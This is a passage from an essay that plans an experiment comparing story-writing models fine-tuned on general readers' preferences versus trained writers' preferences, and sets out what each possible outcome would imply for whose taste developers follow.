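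New general readers would receive a story a day for a month. Half would get stories by the general readers' copy and half by the writers' copy, without being told which. They would compare fresh pairs from both copies on the first and last days, and they could stop reading whenever they liked. A third group would read published stories instead, to show whether a month of reading is enough to make people harder to please.

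If the third panel preferred the writers' copy and the general readers came to prefer it too, the result would count heavily against training on quick choices, because general readers' first preferences would have been a poor guide even to their own tastes. Developers should then use trained writers, or give ordinary raters much more to read before asking them to choose. The experiment would not show which works better.

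The third panel might prefer the writers' copy while general readers still preferred their own after a month. There would then be two lasting tastes, and no evaluation could settle which one a product for the public should follow. A developer could offer both styles, and personalization would become more attractive.

If the third panel had no preference, or favored the general readers' copy, the writers had probably taught the model conventions of their own training that other experts don't share, which would fit Bourdieu's account of taste. An MFA panel would then be a poor standard for fiction in general, even though its members agree with one another. If general readers still moved toward the writers' copy over the month, I would suspect that the third panel had judged too few stories to notice what the readers noticed, and would check its grades for variety.

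The two copies might also turn out equally good, in which case the researchers would compare both with the original model. If both were better, the two groups had mostly wanted the same improvements, as they seem to have done with the fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o. If neither was better, 5,000 choices between very short stories may have been too few to teach the model anything about longer ones, and the experiment wouldn't show whose taste to trust.
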